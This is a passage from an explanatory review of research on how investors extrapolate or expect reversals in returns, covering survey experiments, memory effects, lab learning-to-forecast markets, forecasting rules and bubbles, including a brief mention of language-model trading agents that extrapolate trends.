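This seems to contradict Greenwood and Shleifer. The type of investor partly explains the difference. When Laudenbach and colleagues gave the same task to samples of the general population in Germany and the United States in 2022, people on average expected trends to continue. Among the bank's clients, those with more wealth, investment experience and financial literacy were more likely to expect trends to reverse.

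Laudenbach and colleagues point to a similar contrast in work by Stefan Nagel and Zhengyang Xu, who found that after high returns, US households expected higher returns while the professionals in the Livingston Survey expected lower ones. That comparison is less clear because Livingston forecasters predict the level of the index rather than its return. A forecaster who is slow to raise a predicted level after the index rises will seem to expect a lower return, like the analyst who left the target at 150.

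People can also believe in reversals generally without expecting one now. When a participant's estimate for years like the latest one was 1 point higher, their forecast for the coming year was only 0.13 points higher. During a boom, an investor may know that booms have usually ended badly and still think this one is different. Many investors may have reasoned this way during the boom in technology shares around 2000. Greenwood and Shleifer's data cover both that boom and the crash that followed.

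### Correcting the belief before a crash

After collecting these estimates, Laudenbach and colleagues showed a random half of participants the true average for each range next to their own answer. The other half learned only that the DAX had returned 8.5% a year on average. People who saw the six averages moved their forecasts for the next year by 9% to 14% of the gap between their own estimate and the truth. Someone who had estimated 4.5% for years like the latest one, when the true figure was 8.5%, would raise their forecast by about half a percentage point.

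The information also reduced disagreement. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of forecasts fell from 15 points to 10.6 among people who saw the averages and stayed at 15 among the others. Most of the changes in belief remained four weeks later, when the researchers resurveyed 903 of the participants and repeated the information.

The Covid-19 crash then provided an unplanned test. Between mid-February and mid-March 2020, the German market fell by about 30%, and its return over the previous 12 months went from about 17% to −23%. Investors who believed in reversal should have thought this was a good time to buy, unless the experiment had changed their minds. The table shows how the information affected trading in each week of the crash. A net buyer is someone who bought more shares and equity funds than they sold, by at least 1% of their wealth at the bank.

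| What people's earlier estimates implied | Effect on the chance of being a net buyer | Effect on net purchases, as a share of wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect more after the crash | −2.39 points (*p* < 0.01) | −0.07 points (*p* = 0.42) |
| Expect less, or no change | +2.52 points (*p* = 0.22) | +0.30 points (*p* < 0.05) |
| Difference between the groups | −4.92 points (*p* < 0.05) | −0.36 points (*p* < 0.05) |

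Among the believers in reversal, those who had seen the true averages were less likely to buy during the crash. The published version of the paper (2026) emphasises this result. Seeing the averages had only a small effect on how much they bought, and that effect could have been due to chance. Most of the difference in amounts came from the other group, who bought more if they had learned that returns after bad years had been about average. Over the four weeks, the difference added up to about 1.4% of wealth.

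Both effects are in the direction that the corrected beliefs imply, and random assignment rules out most other explanations. This is unusually strong evidence that beliefs about autocorrelation affect trades, although it comes from one crash and from people who chose to answer a survey.

### From belief to trade

Outside such experiments, investors act on their expectations less than standard theory predicts. In the Vanguard data, investors who expected returns 1 percentage point higher held about 0.65 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares. A standard model without taxes, trading costs or inattention predicts a difference of 4.25 points.

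Part of the gap comes from errors in measuring expectations. When Giglio and colleagues corrected for these, the estimate rose to 1.10. Investors also responded more strongly if they were wealthier or more confident, paid more attention to their accounts, or could trade without paying tax on their gains.

A change in expectations didn't make people more likely to trade, but those who did trade were more likely to buy if they had become more optimistic. The third of investors who were most optimistic before the Covid-19 crash lowered their expectations the most during it and sold the most shares, though the average investor sold little.

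In *Beliefs and Portfolios*, Beutel and Weber (2025) gave people a hypothetical portfolio decision, and their choices responded to their expectations roughly as strongly as the standard model predicts. People therefore seem to mean what they say in surveys, and obstacles such as taxes and inattention probably explain much of why trades in real accounts respond only weakly to expectations. The result also suggests that scale distortion isn't the only way past returns affect forecasts, because it would change the numbers people give but not their willingness to buy.

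### What investors remember

Investors may judge how markets behave from the episodes they remember. Laudenbach and colleagues asked another group of the bank's clients which past events they had thought of while making their estimates. More than half named at least one episode, most often the financial crisis of 2007–09 or the Covid-19 crash. Those who recalled an episode in which returns had reversed were 20 percentage points more likely to believe in reversal. Knowledge of academic research made no clear difference.

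For *Investor Memory and Biased Beliefs* (2025), Jiang, Liu and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 individual investors in China. They asked which market episode came to mind first and what returns the investors remembered earning over periods from one day to five years. On days when the market rose, investors were more likely to recall past booms. They also remembered earning higher returns, and this held after the researchers controlled for actual returns.

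Investors who remembered higher returns also expected higher returns. Those at the 75th percentile of remembered returns for the past month expected 0.7 points more for the next month than those at the 25th percentile, and 1.8 points more for the next year. Remembered returns predicted expectations better than actual returns did. Jiang and colleagues also had trading records for some participants, and those with more positive memories were more likely to buy shares soon after the survey.

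Some of the link between memory and forecasts could arise because investors who are already optimistic remember gains more easily. The evidence that the market's move on the day of the survey affected memory is more convincing, because the investors didn't choose whether the market rose that day.

An investor who remembers only that prices soared in an earlier boom may expect more gains, while one who remembers the crash that followed may expect a reversal. Such recall resembles selective accessibility, in which an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. In the Chinese survey, however, the cue was the market's direction, and Jiang and colleagues did not vary any number that investors saw.

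### Short and long horizons

People seem to look further back when they forecast further ahead. In Forcerank's one-week forecasts, a return from four weeks before the latest one counted only 9% as much as the latest. In Greenwood and Shleifer's surveys, which mostly asked about the next six or twelve months, a return from four quarters before the latest one counted about 10% as much. The weights on past returns fell most slowly in the University of Michigan's survey, which asked about the next two to three years, but that survey had only 22 observations.

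People look further back when they forecast further ahead, but the estimates don't exactly fit Da and colleagues' suggestion that they look back over a fixed multiple of the forecast horizon. If that multiple were the same for investors forecasting a year ahead as for Forcerank's participants, a return from four years earlier would still have a weight of about 9%, but its actual weight was far smaller.

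The direction of a forecast can also depend on its horizon. In the 1980s Jeffrey Frankel and Kenneth Froot found that currency forecasters tended to extrapolate recent moves over the next few weeks but expected a reversal over the next several months to a year. If a currency has risen from 106 to 110 and its usual level is 100, they might predict 112 for next month and 104 for next year. A single anchor can't easily explain both forecasts. People would have to start from the last change for the first and the usual level for the second, as De Bondt proposed for best guesses and ranges.

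Luis Armona, Andreas Fuster and Basit Zafar told randomly chosen US households how much local house prices had changed. The households revised their forecasts for the next year in the direction of the trend, though by less than the data justified. House prices tend to reverse over longer periods, but the households underestimated this, as Laudenbach and colleagues note. People in experiments by Beshears and colleagues also overlooked slow reversals.

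In March 2020, the average return that investors in the Vanguard survey expected over the next year fell below 2%, while their average expectation for the next ten years hardly moved. Suppose an investor expects 5% over the next year and 7% a year over ten years. If they lower the one-year figure to 1% and keep the ten-year figure, the return implied for the other nine years rises from 7.2% to 7.7% a year, as if they expected a partial recovery.

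Investors may have thought so, or they may have repeated a familiar long-run figure without working out what it implied. Bürgi and Ortiz similarly found that professional forecasters seemed to preserve an annual total when they revised a quarter. But investors don't always keep the long-run figure fixed. After the United States announced wide-ranging tariffs in April 2025, the average one-year expectation fell below zero for the first time in the survey, and the ten-year expectation fell too. Giglio and colleagues suggest that investors saw the pandemic as temporary and the tariffs as a lasting burden.

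### Looking for anchors in the survey evidence

Most of this evidence is about extrapolation in general. The surveys show that past returns predict expectations, but they don't show which number a person started from.

Information experiments come closer to a test of anchoring, because researchers decide at random who sees a number. But the number could influence people both as an anchor and as information. Beutel and Weber gave German households facts such as the market's return over the past 12 months. People who learned that the return had been high raised their forecasts on average. They may have believed in trends, or the high number may have anchored their answers, as historical returns did in Kaustia and colleagues' experiments.

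Beutel and Weber also told people about the price-earnings ratio, the price of shares relative to company profits. Economists generally take a high ratio as a sign of low future returns, but participants took it as a sign of high returns. It is more likely that they misunderstood what the ratio means for returns than that they anchored on the number. Beutel and Weber likewise conclude that people have mental models of the market that differ from the evidence. Anchoring could in principle make forecasts higher when the ratio is 25 than when it is 15, but anchors usually have weak effects when they measure something different from what people are estimating.

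Laudenbach and colleagues considered anchoring a possible flaw in their experiment, because participants who had just seen returns between 7.4% and 9.5% might give a forecast in that range without changing their beliefs. So they also asked how far people agreed with verbal statements about trends, which contain no numbers to copy, and the answers again moved in the expected direction. In earlier experiments they cite, the influence of irrelevant numbers had disappeared by the time of a follow-up survey, so an anchor from September is unlikely to explain what people bought in March. For these investors, at least, expecting a reversal was a belief about how returns behave, and correcting that belief changed how they traded.

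Forcerank offers a better test of anchoring than any of the surveys, although its designers had another purpose. Each participant saw ten shares in a random order and dragged them into their own ranking. If people adjusted too little, shares that started near the top would finish too high. Da and colleagues averaged the rankings across participants, which largely cancels out the effect of any one starting order. Comparing each person's starting and final order instead would show how strongly a random anchor affects forecasts of real shares. This comparison could not explain why people favoured recent winners, because the starting order was unrelated to past returns.

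## What happens when forecasts move the price

In most of the research so far, people's forecasts had no effect on the outcome. In real markets, people who expect a price to rise may buy, which pushes the price up and can create a trend if enough of them do it.

Economists use learning-to-forecast experiments to study markets where forecasts move the price. Participants, usually in groups of six, act as advisers to pension funds and forecast the price of an asset for about 50 periods. A computer does the trading, and each fund buys more of the asset when its adviser's forecast is higher. Participants see past prices and their own forecasts but nobody else's, and the researchers pay them only for accuracy.

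Hanaki and colleagues set the price in each period with this rule:

**price = 66 + (average forecast − 66) / 1.05 + a small shock**

The asset's fundamental value, the present value of its future dividends, is 66. If everyone forecasts 66, the price stays there, apart from shocks with a standard deviation of 0.5. If everyone forecasts 87, the price is about 86. The price therefore moves about 95% of the way from the fundamental value to the group's forecast.

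### From a small rise to a bubble

Suppose the price has just risen from 66 to 70. The table shows the next three periods, without shocks, for two groups. One group forecasts by adding the last change to the last price, and the other forecasts the average of all prices so far, starting with 66.

| Period | Forecast: last price plus last change | Price | Forecast: average past price | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
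| 1 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 68.0 | 67.9 |
| 2 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 68.0 | 67.9 |
| 3 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 67.9 | 67.9 |

In the first group, the price keeps rising until the sixth period and the forecasts are nearly right. The small pull towards 66 makes each rise a little smaller than the last, so the price peaks at about 82 and then falls. If this group added 1.3 times the last change instead, the price would go to 74.8, 80.2 and 86.3, with each rise larger than the one before. In the second group, most of the original rise disappears at once and no bubble starts.

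Knowing the fundamental value doesn't help a forecaster much if the others are following a trend. Suppose five people forecast 74 and the sixth forecasts the fundamental value, 66. The price is then 72.3. Under Hanaki and colleagues' payment rule, the five earn about 850 of a possible 1,300 points each and the sixth earns nothing. If all six had forecast 66, all would have earned close to the maximum. Following the trend can therefore be the best choice for each person even though it makes the group's forecasts less accurate over time. Bias is also harder to define here, because the usual test compares forecasts with how a series behaves, and this series depends on the forecasts.

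People follow trends much less when doing so makes their forecasts inaccurate. *Simple Forecasting Heuristics that Make us Smart* (Anufriev, Hommes and Makarewicz, 2019) describes an experiment in which some groups forecast in a market where high forecasts raised the price, and others in a market where high forecasts lowered it. The second market resembles farming, where producers who expect a high price grow more and the extra supply makes the price fall. If the price in this market rises from 60 to 64 and everyone forecasts 68, the next price is about 52. In all six groups in this market, the price soon settled near the fundamental value of 60. Of the seven groups in the first market, four saw persistent price swings and three settled down only towards the end.

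Participants often extrapolated price changes in the market where forecasts were self-fulfilling, but rarely in the market where prices kept reversing. This suggests that they learned which forecasting rule worked. Andreassen's idea about attention could also explain the difference, since people can't notice a run of similar changes when prices keep reversing.

### The rules people use

Simple rules describe most of the forecasts in these experiments. In *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*, Anufriev and Hommes (2012) report that 63 of 84 participants in one set of markets followed a rule based on the last price, the last change and their own previous forecast. Anufriev and Hommes identified four typical rules, which the table applies to a price that has risen from 106 to 110, with an average past price of 100 and a previous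 forecast of 108.

| Rule | Formula | Forecast | Price if everyone uses the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 0.65 × last price + 0.35 × own previous forecast | 109.3 | Moves steadily to the fundamental value |
| Weak trend-following | last price + 0.4 × last change | 111.6 | Moves steadily to the fundamental value |
| Strong trend-following | last price + 1.3 × last change | 115.2 | Swings more and more widely |
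| Anchoring and adjustment | 0.5 × (average past price + last price) + last change | 109.0 | Swings for a long time |

The anchoring-and-adjustment rule starts midway between the average of all past prices and the last price, then adds the full last price change. In the forecasting formula given earlier, *b* is 1, *a* is 0.5 and the reference level is the average past price.

The rule produces oscillations because it combines a belief in the trend with a belief in a return to the average. Suppose the average past price stays at 66, the pricing rule is the one that Hanaki and colleagues used, and the price has just risen from 66 to 70:

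1. The midpoint is 68 and the last change is 4, so everyone forecasts 72 and the price rises to 71.7.
2. The midpoint is now 68.9, but the last change is only 1.7. Everyone forecasts 70.6 and the price falls to 70.4.
3. The last change is now negative and adds to the pull of the average. The price falls to 66.8.
4. The price is almost back at its average, but it has just fallen by 3.6. People expect it to keep falling, and it drops to 63.0.

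The price continues to 60.9, 61.6, 64.6 and 68.2, and the cycle starts again. The average slows each move, but when the price gets back to the average, the last change carries it past. Without shocks, the swings would shrink by about 2% a period, but small shocks are enough to keep them going.

Anufriev and Hommes estimated rules very close to this one for 4 of the 12 participants in two markets with persistent swings, but those rules used the fundamental value instead of the average past price. The researchers had not told participants this value, though they could have calculated it from the dividend and the interest rate.

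The rule's name is weak evidence that people anchor. The rule adds the last price change in full, while psychologists usually expect people to adjust too little. The name would fit the two trend-following rules equally well, because they also start from a number in view and adjust it. Anufriev and colleagues also use the name for a general rule whose starting point can be any weighted average of the last price, the previous forecast and the fundamental value. The name therefore covers even the rational forecast, which this general rule gives when all the weight is on the fundamental value and the last change has no effect.

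### Switching to what has worked

Markets with identical rules and instructions often behaved differently. Some prices settled down, some kept swinging, and others swung widely at first and then calmed. Anufriev and Hommes explain this with a model in which people switch to forecasting rules that have recently predicted well.

In the model, each rule's score depends on its squared errors, with recent errors counting most. Each period, 90% of people keep their rule and the other 10% choose again, favouring rules with better scores. Suppose half of a group uses a trend rule whose last forecast was off by 1, and the other half uses an adaptive rule whose last forecast was off by 2. With the researchers' standard settings and no earlier history, about 77% of those choosing again pick the trend rule, so its share rises from 50% to 52.7%. If the errors stayed the same, the trend rule's share would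 eventually reach about 98%.

The size of forecasting errors depends on which rules people use, so a rule with an early lead can gain more users. When many people follow a trend, the price trends, so trend-following predicts well and more people adopt it. The adaptive rule also does well when many people use it, because the price is then stable. A few early forecasts can determine whether the price trends or stays stable.

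Individual forecasts show some of this switching. One participant forecast the fundamental value of 60 for the first four periods. Most of the others forecast less, so the price stayed well below 60, and the participant began to extrapolate instead.

The table shows how well different rules predicted the next price in four markets. The numbers are average squared errors, so smaller is better.

| Market | Always the fundamental value | Adaptive | Strong trend | Anchoring and adjustment | Switching model |
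| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settles down | 10.82 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Keeps swinging | 9.32 | 4.61 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Swings, then calms | 301 | 210 | 91 | 66 | 41 |
| Large bubble | 138,314 | 28,323 | 2,909 | 16,066 | 2,931 |

Always predicting the fundamental value did worst in every market. The anchoring-and-adjustment rule was the best single rule in both markets with swings, but it did badly in the bubble. In the switching model, more than 90% of people in the bubble used the strong trend rule, and that rule alone predicted about as well as the switching model. The switching model's main advantage is that it predicts reasonably well in every kind of market.

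But Anufriev and Hommes used the model to calculate from prices how many people used each rule, without observing anyone choose one. They also took the four rules from earlier estimates for participants in some of the same markets, so it isn't surprising that the rules fit.

In their 2019 study, Anufriev and colleagues tried to avoid choosing the forecasting rules in advance. Their simulated forecasters adjusted two numbers, the weight on the last price and the weight on the last change, by trying new values and keeping those that would have reduced their past errors. Like the human participants, the simulated forecasters learned to extrapolate when forecasts were self-fulfilling and produced stable prices when high forecasts lowered the price. Trend-following can therefore come from trial and error, without any special pull from the last price. The researchers acknowledge that reproducing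 people's behaviour doesn't prove that people think like the model.

### Forecasting returns in a market

Asking people to forecast returns instead of prices changes their individual forecasts. Hanaki and colleagues used this kind of market to test whether it also changes prices. They put 504 students into 84 markets of six people each. Participants saw either past prices or past returns, and forecast either the next price or the next return. The pricing rule was the same for everyone.

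Markets were more often calm when participants forecast prices than when they forecast returns. In 14 of the 45 markets with price forecasts and 4 of the 39 with return forecasts, the price stayed within 10% of the fundamental value for at least 40 periods in a row. In the median market, the price typically moved by 1.0% a period with price forecasts and 1.8% with return forecasts.

The researchers measured instability in six ways. When they compared the whole distribution of markets, from most to least stable, markets with return forecasts were significantly less stable on five of the six measures. Regressions, which compare averages, mostly showed no significant difference. The one significant regression result was in the opposite direction, with more volatile returns in markets where people forecast prices.

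A few extreme forecasts explain the conflict. Suppose the price is 70 and five people forecast 70, but the sixth types an extra zero and enters 700. The price jumps to about 170, and the others may then extrapolate the jump. If all six instead mean to forecast a return of 2% and one types 20%, the price rises only to about 73. Some participants may also have entered extreme numbers on purpose to see what would happen.

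Hanaki and colleagues counted a forecast as an outlier if it was more than 50% away from the median forecast in its market. Only 112 forecasts (0.4%) were outliers, but they affected 22 of the 45 markets with price forecasts and 7 of the 39 with return forecasts. Without the affected markets, return forecasts made markets significantly less stable than price forecasts did on all six measures in the distribution tests and on four in the regressions.

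Removing outliers this way could bias the comparison, because the question format affected how many markets had them. The researchers therefore also compared the calmer half of the markets in each group, and again found less stability with return forecasts. They found no such effect in the wilder half. This is good evidence that asking for return forecasts makes otherwise calm markets less stable, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes the largest bubbles worse.

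People who forecast returns also extrapolated past price changes more strongly. Andreassen's explanation may apply here, that thinking of a typical price leads people to expect a reversal, while thinking of a typical change leads them to expect a continuation. But Hanaki and colleagues point out that the two groups would differ even if everyone just repeated the latest number. If the price has risen from 68 to 70, repeating the last price gives 70, and repeating the last return gives a price of about 72.1. People who start from the latest number could therefore expect no change when asked for a price and a continued trend when asked for a return.

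The display had no significant effect on stability, though it should have had one if attention to the numbers on the screen were the main cause. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because all participants could see the latest price and write down earlier ones. They may also have converted what they saw into the units of the question.

In another 17 markets, participants could choose whether to see prices or returns and which of the two to forecast. They forecast prices about half the time and returns the other half, and about 80% of the time they forecast whichever they had last looked at. These markets were not systematically more or less stable than the others.

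### Bubbles that speed up

An earlier experiment by Cars Hommes and colleagues, in which participants could forecast prices of up to 1,000 for an asset worth 60, produced much larger bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the six groups produced bubbles. These took about 16 periods on average to peak and then lost half their height in about three.

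In theory, a bubble can occur without any forecasting mistakes. In this market, the price was the average forecast of the next price plus a dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05. If everyone expects the gap between the price and 60 to grow by 5% a period, it does, and all the forecasts are right. But in four of the six groups, people's forecasts implied growth significantly faster than 5%.

*Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* compares two models of three of these bubbles. In one, the growth rate of the gap depends on the size of the gap, so the gap might grow by 10% a period when it is 50 and by 25% when it is 200. In the other, the growth rate depends on the previous growth rate. The first model fitted better, especially late in the bubbles, and the researchers concluded that people anchored their over-optimistic expectations on prices more than on returns.

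Price growth clearly accelerated, but the cause is less clear because the analysis uses market prices, not individual forecasts, and many things increase together in a bubble. For example, if more people switch to a strong trend rule as the price rises, growth will speed up and appear to depend on the price level, even if nobody anchors on a price. The result also doesn't mean people expected the price to return to an old level, since a higher price here went with expectations of even faster growth.

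AI trading agents also extrapolate. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, had language models trade a share with a constant fundamental value of 14. When the latest return was 1 percentage point higher, the models forecast a return about 0.6 points higher over their longest horizon, and older returns had less effect. Some models produced large bubbles, while others kept the price close to 14. Saxena and colleagues ran the learning-to-forecast market with language models, and two models that normally forecast the fundamental value began following the trend when the other five participants did.

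### Less time, smaller bubbles

Researchers could also test the role of adjustment by putting forecasters under time pressure. If people start at the last price and then adjust for the trend, hurrying them should keep their forecasts closer to the last price. In a market where forecasts are self-fulfilling, that should also make bubbles smaller.

Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024), in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, gave some groups 25 seconds for each forecast and others 6. The fundamental value was 126.4. The price rose above 500 in 9 of the 12 markets with 25 seconds, and in none of the 10 markets with 6 seconds. Some hurried participants had run out of time while typing, so the researchers ran 9 more markets in which a forecast counted only if the person submitted it. The price passed 500 in a total of five periods across those 9 markets.

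Hurried participants tended to use simpler rules based on the last price, while those with more time extrapolated trends. This fits the idea that people start from the last price and adjust, stopping sooner when hurried. The quiz experiments of Röseler and colleagues fit that idea less well, because time limits had no clear effect on anchoring. But the hurried participants in the market may just have chosen an easier rule, without adjusting at all. The market also magnifies small differences between groups. If hurried people extrapolate slightly less at first, prices trend less, which leaves less of a trend for anyone to extrapolate later.

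These markets ran for about 150 periods, three times as long as usual. When people had 25 seconds, bubbles tended to shrink over time, though some came back after the price had seemed to settle. In some of the markets where people had less time, bubbles appeared only later, perhaps because people had got used to the pace and learned to extrapolate.
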